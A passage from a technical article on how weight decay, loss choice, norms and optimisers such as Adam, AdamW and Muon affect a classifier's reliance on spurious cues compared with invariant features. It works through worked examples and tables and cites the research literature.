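At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero, which gives

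average of [label × feature × (1 − margin)] = λ × weight

The left side has two parts. One is the class mean times the average shortfall, where the shortfall is 1 − margin. The other comes from the feature's spread. When the feature is above its mean, the margin is higher and the shortfall smaller, which subtracts the within-class variance times the weight. The other feature contributes nothing to this second part, because the two are independent. Rearranging gives

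class mean × average shortfall = (within-class variance + λ) × weight

The average shortfall is the same for both features, so each weight is proportional to

class mean ÷ (within-class variance + λ)

Statisticians call this rule regularised discriminant analysis. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) gives the version for correlated features, in which a covariance matrix replaces the separate variances. *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization* (Mai and Liao, 2019) confirms that the rule's weights are proportional to those of ridge regression. With λ = 0 and unlimited data from Gaussian classes, the rule gives the most accurate linear classifier for the training distribution. According to *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, the penalty is merely a heuristic in classification, useful because covariance estimates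 from limited data are unstable; that purpose does not favour invariant features.

Dividing the cue's weight by the invariant feature's gives

(cue mean ÷ invariant mean) × (invariant variance + λ) ÷ (cue variance + λ)

A stronger penalty lowers the ratio of the cue's weight to the invariant feature's weight if the cue has the smaller within-class variance, and raises it if the cue has the larger variance. If the variances are equal, the penalty shrinks both weights without changing their ratio. In every case, the ratio of the weights approaches the ratio of the class means as λ grows.

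### A tighter cue loses part of its advantage

In the two-feature example, both features have a class mean of 1. The within-class variance is 0.213 for the invariant feature and 0.0033 for the cue, so a stronger penalty lowers the cue's relative weight.

| λ | Invariant weight | Cue weight | Cue ÷ invariant | Accuracy on a flipped test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.981 | 64 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.932 | 17 | 0% |
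| 0.1 | 0.230 | 0.698 | 3.0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.292 | 0.353 | 1.2 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.082 | 0.083 | 1.02 | 49% |

The invariant weight grows almost twentyfold between λ = 0 and λ = 1, even though the penalty applies to it too. Sharing the score between two features reduces the norm, and this reduction matters more as λ rises. But the ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight never falls below 1, because the two features have equal class means. Accuracy therefore stays below 50% when the spurious cue is flipped at test time.

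Without a penalty, the ratio is 64, much higher than the max-margin ratio of 4.5. The squared loss also counts margins above 1 as errors, so it favours a feature that gives every example nearly the same margin.

All the classifiers in the table get every ordinary test example right, so accuracy on ordinary validation data would give no reason to prefer one value of λ to another. Squared loss on such data would favour λ = 0, where the classifier relies most on the cue.

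A penalty can remove a cue entirely if the cue's class mean is zero. In an earlier example, the cue was useless on its own but cancelled the variation in the invariant feature. The cue and the feature are dependent within a class, so calculating their weights requires the matrix version of the formula. The cue's weight equals the invariant feature's at λ = 0, falls to 0.68 of it at λ = 0.1 and 0.18 at λ = 1, and keeps falling towards zero as λ grows.

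### A noisier cue gains weight

Now take the four-point dataset from the last section, with a cue of +10 or −10 that is right 90% of the time. The invariant feature has a class mean of 1 and no within-class variance. The cue has a class mean of 8 and a within-class variance of 100 − 64 = 36, so a stronger penalty raises its relative weight. Multiplying the cue's weight by 10 to get its contribution to the score gives

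cue contribution ÷ invariant contribution = 80λ ÷ (36 + λ)

| λ | Invariant contribution | Cue contribution | Cue ÷ invariant | Accuracy on a flipped test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 2.2 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 17 | 10% |

The two contributions are equal at λ = 36/79, or about 0.46. Above that value, the classifier follows the cue whenever the two features disagree. The cue needs only a tenth of the weight to move the score as far, and once λ is large enough, the reduction in the penalty outweighs the errors on the exceptions.

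Unlike in the two-feature example, ordinary validation data would reveal the problem here, because validation accuracy falls from 100% to 90% at the same value of λ.

The effect of the penalty depends on the cue's scale. With a cue of ±1, the ratio of the cue's contribution to the invariant feature's rises with λ but never exceeds 0.8, so the cue cannot overrule the invariant feature. It can do so at some penalty only if its scale is above about 1.12. With a very large cue, the two contributions are equal at λ = 0.45, and increasing the scale from 10 to 1,000 barely changes that value.

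Changing the units can reverse the effect of a penalty. If the cue in the two-feature example is ten times as large, its within-class variance is 0.33, more than the invariant feature's 0.213. Without a penalty, the cue still contributes 64 times as much as the invariant feature, but strengthening the penalty raises this ratio towards 100. If the cue is a tenth of its original size, strengthening the penalty lowers the ratio from 64 towards 0.01. The comparison of variances therefore holds only for the units the model receives.

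### The penalty in terms of total variance

Holstege and colleagues rewrite the penalty in a form that helps to explain both results. They describe the data by its principal directions, which are combinations of features that are uncorrelated with one another over the whole dataset. They then rescale each direction to have a variance of 1. For centred data, the penalty becomes

λ × sum over directions of (rescaled weight)² ÷ total variance

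Using a direction with little total variance therefore adds more to the penalty. The rewriting does not change the loss, and it is valid for both fixed and vanishing penalties.

A principal direction usually mixes the two features, because both are correlated with the label. When the cue is ±10, one direction is almost purely the cue and has a total variance of 100.6. The other is mostly the invariant feature, with a small negative amount of the cue, and has a total variance of 0.36. Weight decay penalizes a change of the same size in the score 281 times as much along the second direction as along the first.

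Without a penalty, the classifier combines the two directions so that their cue parts cancel and only the invariant feature remains. At λ = 0.46, ridge regression keeps 99.5% of the component along the first direction but only 44% along the second. The cue parts no longer cancel, so the cue gets a positive weight.

In the two-feature example, the principal directions are roughly the sum of the features, with a total variance of 2.11, and their difference, with a total variance of 0.10. The unpenalised classifier moves weight from the invariant feature to the cue along the difference direction. At λ = 0.1, ridge regression keeps 95% of the component along the sum but only 51% along the difference, which brings the two weights closer together.

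In both cases the penalty mostly suppresses a low-variance contrast between the features. This helps when the contrast gives the cue its advantage and hurts when the classifier needs the contrast to cancel the cue. Whitening, a preprocessing step that gives all principal directions the same total variance, would make the penalty treat them equally.

### Logistic loss

With logistic loss there is no equally simple formula, but the weights at the minimum satisfy

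2λ × weight = average of [label × feature ÷ (1 + e^margin)]

A very strong penalty keeps all the weights, and therefore all the margins, close to zero. The factor 1 ÷ (1 + e^margin) is then close to ½ for every example, so each weight is approximately its class mean divided by 4λ. Ridge regression has the same limit, and the first step of gradient descent from zero points in the same direction. Mai and Liao show that the examples become equally influential in this way for any loss in the broad class of smooth, convex losses they study.

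They also cover moderate penalties when the classes are Gaussian and the number of features is comparable to the number of examples. In this setting, the weights follow the ridge formula with a rescaled penalty, plus a random error from the finite sample. So the same comparison of variances determines how a penalty affects the weights on average, as long as the rescaled penalty rises with λ.

The two-feature example is not Gaussian, and its classes are separable, so a vanishing penalty leads to the max-margin ratio of 4.5 instead of 64. Solving the condition above numerically gives the following results for logistic loss with unlimited data.

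| λ | Cue weight ÷ invariant weight | Accuracy on a flipped test |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 4.5 | 0% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 2.4 | 0% |
| 0.001 | 1.6 | 13% |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 41% |
| 1 | 1.03 | 48% |

A stronger penalty again lowers the cue's relative weight without removing its advantage. Much smaller values of λ are enough to do this, partly because the logistic loss is flatter than the squared loss near a margin of zero.

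With the cue of ±10, the cue and the invariant feature contribute equally at λ = 0.036 under logistic loss and at λ = 0.46 under squared loss. At λ = 0.0001, the default weight decay for ResNet50, the cue contributes 0.18 times as much as the invariant feature. These thresholds do not apply to ResNet50 itself, because a network's internal features have their own scales.

Reweighting the exceptions to count as much in total as the ordinary examples removes the problem here. The cue's class mean is then zero, so the cue gets no weight at any positive λ, under either loss. This requires unlimited data, or at least a classifier that cannot memorise the exceptions.

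### Measuring reliance with many features

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses ridge regression with finite data and many features. In its model, each input has a core part and a spurious part, each made up of d numbers. The target is a linear function of the core part plus random noise. The spurious part is related to the target only through its correlation with the core part.

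To measure reliance on the spurious part, they replace an example's core part with one from an unrelated example, keep the rest, and compute the covariance between the model's output on this composite and the original label. The covariance is zero for a model that ignores the spurious part. For instance, they might take an image of a boat on blue water and replace the boat with a truck. If the output still tends towards "boat", the water must be the reason.

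Without a penalty, and with more examples than features, the measure is zero on average. Least squares then recovers the true weights plus an error that comes only from label noise. The true weights on the spurious part are zero, and the error averages to zero over repeated draws of the noise. In a single training set the measure can differ from zero, but it is small when examples greatly outnumber features.

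A penalty changes this even with unlimited data. Bombari and Mondelli give a simple version based on coloured digits, in which the shape and the colour are each ±1 and have a correlation of α. For α = 0.8, which corresponds to a colour that is right 90% of the time, their formula gives:

| Penalty | Shape weight | Colour weight | Colour ÷ shape | Their measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
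| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.05 |

The measure peaks at a penalty of 0.6 and then falls, because a strong penalty shrinks all outputs towards zero. Meanwhile, the colour's weight relative to the shape's keeps rising. In regression, a smaller output does mean that the colour has a smaller effect. But in classification only the sign of the score counts, so the classifier can still rely on the colour when a strong penalty makes the measure low.

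### Why tuning on ordinary data can increase reliance

Practitioners usually choose the penalty that gives the lowest loss on held-out data resembling the training set. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain conditions, this penalty lies in a range where their measure is positive and still rising.

A penalty reduces the errors that come from noisy labels, and at first this benefit grows in proportion to the penalty. It also pulls the weights away from their true values, but the resulting loss grows only with the square of the penalty. Some penalty is therefore always better than none for the ordinary test loss. The measure of reliance on the cue also rises as the penalty increases from zero, and the conditions ensure that it peaks at a larger penalty than the one that minimizes the ordinary loss.

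Using the cue also does little damage on ordinary test data, where most boats are still on blue water.

The conditions are fairly demanding. The core features must be uncorrelated with one another and have a variance of 1, and there must be many more examples than features. How many more depends on the smallest total variance along any principal direction. Bombari and Mondelli point out that the standard digit dataset has 60,000 images and about 2,000 features with colour included. But at a ratio of 30 to 1, their condition requires the smallest variance to be at least 13% of the average. Real images are unlikely to meet this, since neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical.

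Their experiments suggest that the pattern holds beyond the cases covered by the proof. With both Gaussian data and coloured digits, the ordinary test loss fell while the measure rose over a range around λ = 0.1. The measure peaked at about λ = 1 for the Gaussian data and about λ = 10 for the digits.

Mai and Liao found a related incentive in classification, though they did not study spurious cues. They simulated logistic regression with 300 features and 900 examples. When the within-class variance was the same in every direction, the error was lowest at extremely large penalties, because a stronger penalty reduced random error without changing the average direction of the weights. When the variance differed between directions, the best penalty was finite. Ordinary validation can thus favour a strong penalty for reasons unrelated to a cue.

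The direction of the effect may differ for other kinds of harm. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) also analyses ridge regression, and suggests that an intermediate penalty may prevent a single model from showing more bias than separate models for each group would.

### Finite data and wide models act like a stronger penalty

Bombari and Mondelli's main theorem connects finite training sets to the calculations for unlimited data. When the numbers of examples and features are both large, a model trained with penalty λ has almost the same value of their measure as a model trained on unlimited data with a larger penalty, τ. The two penalties satisfy

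1 − λ/τ = (1 ÷ number of examples) × sum over directions of [total variance ÷ (total variance + τ)]

The same relation makes it possible to add noise features to the example with a cue of ±10. If each noise feature has a variance of 1, the relation becomes approximately

τ = λ + (noise features ÷ examples) × τ ÷ (1 + τ)

The cue overtakes the invariant feature when τ reaches 0.46. With squared loss, this corresponds to the following values of λ:

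| Noise features per training example | λ at which the contributions are equal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 1.46 | 0 |

Noise features therefore lower the penalty at which the classifier starts to depend more on the cue than on the invariant feature. With more than about 1.46 noise features per example, this happens even when λ is zero, for the smallest-norm classifier that fits the training labels exactly. This is the squared-loss counterpart of the memorisation result in the last section, where the max-margin classifier started to depend more on the cue at roughly 0.75 noise features per example.

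Random features, like noise features, can produce such an effect. Bombari and Mondelli also study models trained on random features, like those in the simulations of Sagawa and colleagues. Such a model resembles a wide two-layer network with a fixed random first layer and a non-linear activation function. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, if it is sufficiently wide, such a model makes almost the same predictions as linear ridge regression with a positive penalty, even if λ is zero.

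To see why, we can split each activation into a linear part and a non-linear remainder. In a very wide model, the remainders of different training examples are almost uncorrelated, so they act like a separate noise coordinate for each example. If the linear part falls short of an example's label, the remainder can make up the shortfall, but this adds to the squared norm in proportion to the shortfall squared. Minimising the total squared norm therefore means minimising the squared norm of the linear weights plus a multiple of the summed squared shortfalls, which is ridge regression.

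For λ = 0, the implied penalty is

(strength of the non-linear part ÷ strength of the linear part) × (number of input features ÷ number of examples)

where the strengths are the squared sizes of the two parts of the activation. It is larger for strongly non-linear activations and shrinks as the training set grows. In an experiment with 800 input features and 2,000 examples, the tanh activation gave an implied penalty of about 0.05, and the measure of reliance was clearly positive without any explicit penalty. A more nearly linear activation gave about 0.005, and the measure was close to zero.

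Two-layer networks trained on coloured digits and on CIFAR-10 boats and trucks also relied on the cue when the penalty was small or zero. This agrees with the random-feature result, but the theorem does not cover networks whose first layer changes during training. It also requires the number of random features to grow faster than the number of examples.

### A penalised run with noise features

Puli and colleagues tried weight decay on their linear model with 1,000 training examples, 800 features and a cue of ±10. They used AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. A coefficient of 10⁻⁸ worked best, with about 50% accuracy on the flipped test, which was higher than without weight decay. Smaller coefficients made little difference, and larger ones gave lower accuracy than no weight decay.

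With weight decay at 10⁻⁸, the loss on new exceptions was lower than with no weight decay, so the model was overfitting less. The loss was still higher than on new ordinary examples, which shows that the model continued to use the cue. According to Puli and colleagues, larger coefficients do harm because they limit the norm, and for a given norm, the large cue combined with noise reduces the loss more than the invariant feature does. In the example without noise features, a stronger penalty also increases the cue's contribution.

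The improvement at 10⁻⁸ may instead have come from weight decay speeding up the slow approach to the max-margin classifier. A tiny penalty should bring the model close to that classifier, whose accuracy on the flipped test with 800 features was estimated in the last section at 52%. Larger penalties may have moved the model past it towards the class means, where the cue has eight times the weight of the invariant feature.

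This explanation is uncertain because the coefficient is so small. In AdamW, a coefficient of 10⁻⁸ with a step size of at most 1 shrinks the weights by no more than one part in 100 million per step, so a million steps would directly remove only about 1% of their size. If the optimiser instead added the penalty to the gradient, as the original Adam does, the effect could be much larger late in training, when the gradient of the loss is also tiny.

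## Shallow networks and other optimisers: a different norm, a different choice

So far, the size of the weights has meant their Euclidean norm, which weight decay keeps small in a linear model. Networks with more than one layer, and optimisers other than gradient descent, can keep a different norm small, and the same training data then lead to a different classifier.

### Three norms, three classifiers

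In the two-feature example, the hardest training example requires 0.2 × invariant weight + 0.9 × cue weight to be at least 1. The smallest weights that meet this requirement depend on how we measure their size:

| What is kept small | Invariant weight | Cue weight | Accuracy on a flipped test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | 0 | 1.11 | 0% |
| Euclidean norm | 0.24 | 1.06 | 0% |
| Largest absolute weight | 0.91 | 0.91 | 50% |

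If the norm is the sum of absolute weights, a unit of weight adds the same amount to it on either feature. A unit on the cue adds 0.9 to the hardest example's margin and a unit on the invariant feature adds only 0.2, so all the weight goes on the cue. With the Euclidean norm, adding a small second weight barely increases the norm, so the invariant feature gets some weight too, and the ratio of cue weight to invariant weight is the familiar 4.5 to 1. If the norm is the largest absolute weight, raising the second weight to match the first doesn't increase it, so the ratio is 1 to 1.

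Halving the cue's scale raises accuracy on the flipped test to 42% under the Euclidean norm and 81% under the largest-weight norm, but leaves it at 0% under the sum norm. Under the sum norm, the model switches to the invariant feature only when the cue's scale falls below 0.22, and then it doesn't use the cue at all.

The norms also differ in how heavily they penalise memorisation. The table gives the error on a flipped test when the exceptions are again at (0.2, −1.1), each with its own noise coordinate of length 1.

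| Exceptions | Sum of absolute weights | Euclidean norm | Largest absolute weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 44% | 19% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 19% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 19% |

When there is one exception, keeping the cue requires a sum of 3.3 and dropping it requires 5. A second exception raises the sum for keeping it to 5.6, so minimising the sum now means dropping the cue. If the largest weight is minimised instead, further exceptions change nothing, because ten noise weights of the same size have the same maximum as one.

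The choice also depends on how the noise is spread over the inputs. If each exception's noise still has length 1 but covers 100 pixels, with a value of 0.1 in each, the Euclidean norm of the weights needed to memorise it is unchanged. The sum of absolute weights needed is ten times as large, so when training minimises that sum, a single exception is enough to remove the cue. The largest weight needed is a tenth as large, so when training minimises the largest weight, the classifier keeps its even split however many exceptions there are.

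### Weight decay on pairs of weights

The sum of absolute weights appears in a very simple two-layer network. Let the network multiply each feature by a weight u, multiply the result by a second weight v, and add up the features' contributions. The scores are still linear in the features, with the product uv in place of a single weight. Weight decay adds λ(u² + v²) to the loss for each feature, and

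u² + v² = 2|uv| + (|u| − |v|)²

The second term is zero when u and v have the same size, so the smallest penalty for a given product is 2λ|uv|. For a product of 1, the penalty is 2λ if the weights are 1 and 1, but 4.25λ if they are 2 and ½. Minimising the loss plus weight decay therefore gives the same scores as minimising the loss plus 2λ times the sum of the absolute values of the products.

Training also balances the pairs. With very small steps, the gradient of the loss changes u² and v² by equal amounts, so only weight decay affects their difference, which shrinks like e^(−4λt). In the two-feature example, the best solution under a vanishing penalty uses only the cue, whereas a single-layer model would also use the invariant feature a little.

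The pairing causes this, not the extra layer. If every feature feeds into every hidden unit of a two-layer linear network, one unit can carry any combination of features. The smallest penalty is then 2λ times the Euclidean norm of the combined weights, and the ratio stays at 4.5 to 1. Many networks apply a ReLU at each hidden unit, which passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Applying the same identity to each unit gives a penalty of 2λ times the sum, over all units, of the absolute output weight times the Euclidean norm of the input weights. Weight decay then acts like a Euclidean norm on the input weights within each unit and like a sum of absolute weights across units.

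### What the margin theorems for networks guarantee

Without a penalty, gradient descent on a linear model tends to the Euclidean max-margin classifier. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends part of this result to homogeneous networks, where multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks can have this property. Once the training loss is below a certain threshold, a smoothed version of the margin, divided by the appropriate power of the weight norm, keeps increasing. This normalised margin converges to the value at a KKT point of the max-margin problem, which is a point that meets the first-order conditions for an optimum.

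For a linear model, only the best solution meets those conditions, but a network can have several KKT points. The network with pairs of weights has one that uses only the cue, with a sum of absolute products of 1.11, and another that uses only the invariant feature, with a sum of 5. The second is a KKT point because, when both of the cue's weights are zero, changing just one of them leaves their product at zero. This point is unstable, because a small positive cue product would grow about five times as fast, in relative terms, as the invariant one. But all the weights grow so slowly late in training that the cue could take a very long time to catch up.

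Chizat and Bach obtained a stronger result in 2020 for a narrower class of networks. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) summarises it as showing that infinitely wide two-layer networks with smooth homogeneous units maximise the margin relative to the variation norm. This norm measures the function the network computes and is closely related to the sum over hidden units derived above. The result assumes that the weights converge in direction.

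Neither theorem gives the norm required to compute a particular feature. For a feature that is linear in the input, the single-feature margin determines that norm. A bird's shape is not linear in the pixels, and the norm required to compute it depends on the architecture.

We can calculate the norm needed for very simple functions. Suppose two inputs are each +1 or −1, and the label is +1 when they differ and −1 when they agree. This is the XOR function, which no linear classifier can compute. A third input is the cue. To give every example a margin of 1, a two-layer ReLU network without constant terms needs its sum over hidden units to be at least 2 if it uses the cue and 2.83 if it uses XOR. If the cue always matches the label, the smallest-norm network uses only the cue. If there are exceptions that the network cannot memorise, fitting every example requires a sum of at least 2.83, which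 a network that ignores the cue achieves.

### Adam's two limits

For each weight, the Adam optimiser keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, adding a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, to the root to avoid dividing by zero. While gradients change slowly and are much larger than ε, the result is close to +1 or −1, so every weight moves about equally far. In the two-feature example, both weights rise together, giving the solution that minimises the largest weight.

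Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that this holds for linear classifiers in general. They set ε to zero, used the whole training set at each step, and let the step size shrink towards zero. Under these conditions, the smallest margin divided by the largest weight approaches its maximum. If the step size falls like 1/√t, the gap to that maximum shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/4), much faster than the 1/log t rate of gradient descent.

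With a positive ε, Adam eventually tends to the Euclidean solution instead. Once the gradients are far below ε, Adam divides them all by nearly the same number, so it behaves like gradient descent. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long this change takes when the step size falls like a power of t between t^(−1/3) and 1/t. The updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps that grows like a power of log(1/ε). The number of steps needed to reach a given Euclidean margin, larger than that of the largest-weight solutions, grows like a power of 1/ε.

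The delay arises because the weights are already large by then and grow only logarithmically afterwards. In the two-feature example, both weights are about 17 when the gradient reaches 10⁻⁸. If we count only the hardest example and use the exponential loss, changing the ratio of the weights from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1 would take over 10¹⁵ further steps at a constant step size of 0.001. In Fan and Szepesvári's experiments, with 64 examples and 128 features, about 83% of the gap between the two solutions still remained when Adam's updates closely matched the gradient. For training runs of ordinary length, the largest-weight solution is therefore the more relevant limit of full-batch Adam.

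This may explain why Puli and colleagues' model with 300 features and a cue of ±10 failed the flipped test, which the Euclidean max-margin classifier should have passed. With the largest-weight norm, the same Gaussian approximation gives a cue contribution about eight times that of the invariant feature, and an accuracy of about 28% on the flipped test. It predicts 84% accuracy on new ordinary examples and 22% on new exceptions, not far from the measured 90% and 30%. Memorisation needs only a small norm here because it can use hundreds of noise weights at once. This explanation holds only if they trained that model with Adam or a similar optimiser.

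Small batches can change the limit. Baek, Song and Yun (2025) studied Adam with one example per step in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*. Adam then averages the squared gradients of individual examples instead of the squared gradient of the total loss, so the ratio is no longer close to ±1. If all the features of an example have the same absolute value, this version converges to the Euclidean solution. Otherwise, it can favour a norm that depends on the data. Under their approximation for slowly changing averages, the two-feature example still ends at 1 to 1, because a single hardest training example dominates late in training. Signum, which takes the sign of the averaged gradient, tends to the largest-weight solution for any batch size if it averages over enough steps.

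For networks, Gronich and Vardi prove that Adam without ε tends to a KKT point of the problem that minimises the largest weight. They assume a shrinking step size, weights that converge in direction with a positive margin, and a smooth homogeneous model, which rules out ordinary ReLU units. The network with pairs of weights is smooth and homogeneous. Its best solution when minimising the largest weight splits the weight evenly between the cue and the invariant feature, whereas its best solution when minimising the Euclidean norm of the same weights uses the cue alone.

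### AdamW turns weight decay into a cap

Adding weight decay to Adam does not bring back the Euclidean penalty if the decay is separate from the gradient step, as in AdamW. Gronich and Vardi cite a 2024 result by Xie and Li that any limit of AdamW meets the first-order conditions for minimising the loss under a bound on the largest weight. The bound arises because Adam's part of the step moves a weight by at most about one step size, while decay shrinks it by the step size times the decay coefficient times the weight. These two changes balance when the weight reaches 1 divided by the coefficient, so it stops growing there.

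In the two-feature example, both weights therefore rise to the cap and stay equal, whatever the coefficient. When the cue is ±10 and right 90% of the time, and there are no noise features, the invariant weight rises to the cap while the examples where the cue is wrong limit the cue's contribution. Under logistic loss, the cue contributes more than the invariant feature only if the cap is below 1.4, which requires a coefficient above about 0.7. With an ordinary penalty on the squared norm, the cue overtook the invariant feature at λ = 0.036, though the two coefficients measure different things.

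With a coefficient of 10⁻⁸, the best in Puli and colleagues' AdamW experiment, the cap is 100 million. No weight in such a run would come near that, so the cap cannot explain the small improvement they found.

### Muon and the spectral norm

Muon, a recent optimiser for large language models, works on whole weight matrices. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches inputs along different directions, and the largest is the spectral norm. Muon is designed to set all the non-zero singular values of each update to 1. A linear classifier with a single score has a one-row weight matrix, whose only singular value is the row's Euclidean length. In the two-feature example, Muon would therefore end at the same 4.5 to 1 ratio as gradient descent.

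The distinction matters when the weights form a larger matrix. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) gives an example with one training input, a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The Euclidean solution has diagonal weights in the ratio 2 to 1, while the spectral solution has equal diagonal weights. Exact Muon tends to the spectral solution. The version used in practice first divides the update by its size plus a small constant, then approximates the singular values with a few polynomial steps.

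Wu and colleagues prove that with this constant and a fixed number of polynomial steps, Muon tends to the Euclidean solution for linear classifiers if the step size is small enough. Late in training, the gradient is far smaller than the constant, so the polynomial's inputs are tiny. The polynomial is nearly linear on such inputs, so the update becomes proportional to the gradient. Removing the constant does not by itself restore the spectral solution. In the diagonal example, one step of the cubic polynomial gives a ratio of 1.57 and two steps give 1.22. The theorem does not include weight decay, and it describes a limit. If the change to the Euclidean solution comes as late as it does in Adam, ordinary runs may never reach it.

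### Which feature training learns first

A norm describes the solution that training eventually reaches, but a network may also rely on a cue because it learns that cue first. Longer training weakens this effect of learning order but strengthens a preference that comes from the norm.

Multiplying weights together can magnify a small advantage. Suppose a cue has a class mean of 2 and the invariant feature has a class mean of 1. In a network that gives each feature a pair of weights and multiplies them, let both products start at one millionth. When the cue's product reaches 1, the invariant feature's product is about one thousandth. A single-layer model starting from zero would have weights in the ratio 2 to 1. This difference arises before any example has a large enough margin to matter less than the others, so it does not come from maximising the margin.

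Theorems on early training in wide networks give similar starting rates. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, the cue's contribution at first grows in proportion to its squared size times how many more examples pair it with one class than with the other. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a corresponding condition for networks so wide that they are almost linear in their weights. The cue leads when its strength times (2 × majority share − 1) exceeds the strength of the invariant feature. With a majority share of 95%, as in Waterbirds, the cue leads if it is more than about 1.11 times as strong as the invariant feature.

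The bound based on noise-to-signal ratios, mentioned in the third section, applies somewhat later. Yang, Gan and colleagues, who wrote *Identifying Spurious Biases*, define the ratio as a feature's standard deviation divided by its size. For examples that follow the cue, their upper bound on the core feature's contribution is about

√2 × cue's ratio ÷ core feature's ratio

The proof assumes a squared loss, balanced classes and a vanishing share of exceptions. It also assumes that a linear model that matches the network on whole examples also matches it on isolated features. For a target output of 1, the ratios from the two-feature example (0.058 and 0.46) give a bound of 0.18.

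This result applies early in training, after the network's linear approximation has converged but before the network learns non-linear functions, so it does not depend on which feature the network learned first. In the two-feature example, unpenalised least squares gives the invariant feature a weight of only 0.015, well within the bound. Least squares favours the cue there because squared loss penalises within-class variance, which requires neither a small norm nor learning the cue first.

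### A linear cue and an XOR signal

Training order has a clearer role when the invariant feature is non-linear. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed the XOR task described above, with a linear cue and many irrelevant ±1 inputs. They trained both layers of a ReLU network by stochastic gradient descent, estimating the gradient at each step from a small batch of new examples.

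The cue's weights soon align in sign with the output weights and then grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow exponentially, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of √d, where d is the number of inputs. Once the cue gives ordinary examples large margins, those examples contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the network nearly stops learning XOR.

The theorem requires exceptions to be much rarer than 1 in log d. After about log(d)/η steps, where η is the step size, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions as d grows. Without the cue, a network could learn XOR in about the same number of steps.

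The suppression comes from the order of learning and the limited number of steps that the theorem covers. The norm cannot explain it, because every batch is new, so the network cannot memorise the exceptions, and the smallest-norm network that fits them all ignores the cue. A substantial penalty could still favour the cue when exceptions are rare, since the cue needs a sum of 2 instead of 2.83.

If exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, XOR can catch up. LaBonte and Muthukumar show this in simulations with 100 inputs, and derive a formula for the time it takes in an idealised network with one hidden unit. For an XOR weight that starts at 0.01, their formula gives:

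| Share of exceptions | Steps × step size until XOR overtakes the cue |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13 |
| 1% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 404 |

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found the same kind of delay in experiments where the core feature and the cue were both products of several ±1 inputs. The network learned the core feature more slowly when the cue used fewer inputs or agreed with the label more often. With unlimited data, it eventually fitted the core feature perfectly, even when the cue agreed with the label 99% of the time. On limited datasets, slower learning was associated with poorer performance, perhaps because the network had time to memorise the examples where the cue was wrong before it learned the core feature. The network still represented the cue after learning the core feature, mostly in separate hidden units.

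### Optimisers also change the order

In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues compared gradient descent with Adam on a two-layer ReLU network. One class forms a single cluster and the other forms two, so the best boundary bends and uses two features. They prove that gradient descent learns a straight boundary based on one feature, while Adam without its running averages learns to use both. The proof uses a linear loss, so an example's influence on the gradient doesn't shrink as its margin grows. The difference therefore comes from Adam's equal-sized steps in every weight, not from a max-margin limit.

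Using more features does not always reduce reliance on a spurious cue. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one pixel, either faint or bright, to each handwritten digit at a position that revealed the label. On digits without the pixel, stochastic gradient descent was more accurate than Muon after training with a faint pixel, but less accurate after training with a bright one. Their explanation is that gradient descent learns the strongest feature first, which helps when that feature is the digit, whereas Muon learns the digit and the pixel at similar speeds.

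This contrast depends on batch size. According to *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026), noise from small batches makes Muon's average update depend on gradient size again, so the model learns stronger features first.

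## What weight decay does in trained networks

In a linear model trained by gradient descent, weight decay only penalises the squared norm. In a deep network, it can change how much the network relies on a cue in three ways: it keeps the norm small, it can stop the network from memorising exceptions, and it acts like a higher learning rate in layers that feed into a normalisation step. Few experiments change only one of these, so it helps to work out what each would do alone.

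### A smaller norm

The preference for small weights carries over most directly to a network's last layer, which is a linear classifier on the features that the earlier layers compute. The rule from the ridge formula should roughly hold there, so a stronger penalty takes relative weight away from whichever feature has the smaller within-class variance. But that comparison depends on the scale of the features, which the earlier layers set during training, so the images alone are not enough to predict which feature will lose relative weight in a given network.

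### Fewer memorised exceptions

Memorising an exception takes extra weight, so a penalty discourages it. Take a linear model with squared loss and an exception with its own noise coordinate of length 1. Suppose the other features leave its margin somewhat short of 1. If the exception has a share a of the total weight in the loss, the best noise weight makes up this fraction of the shortfall:

a ÷ (a + λ)

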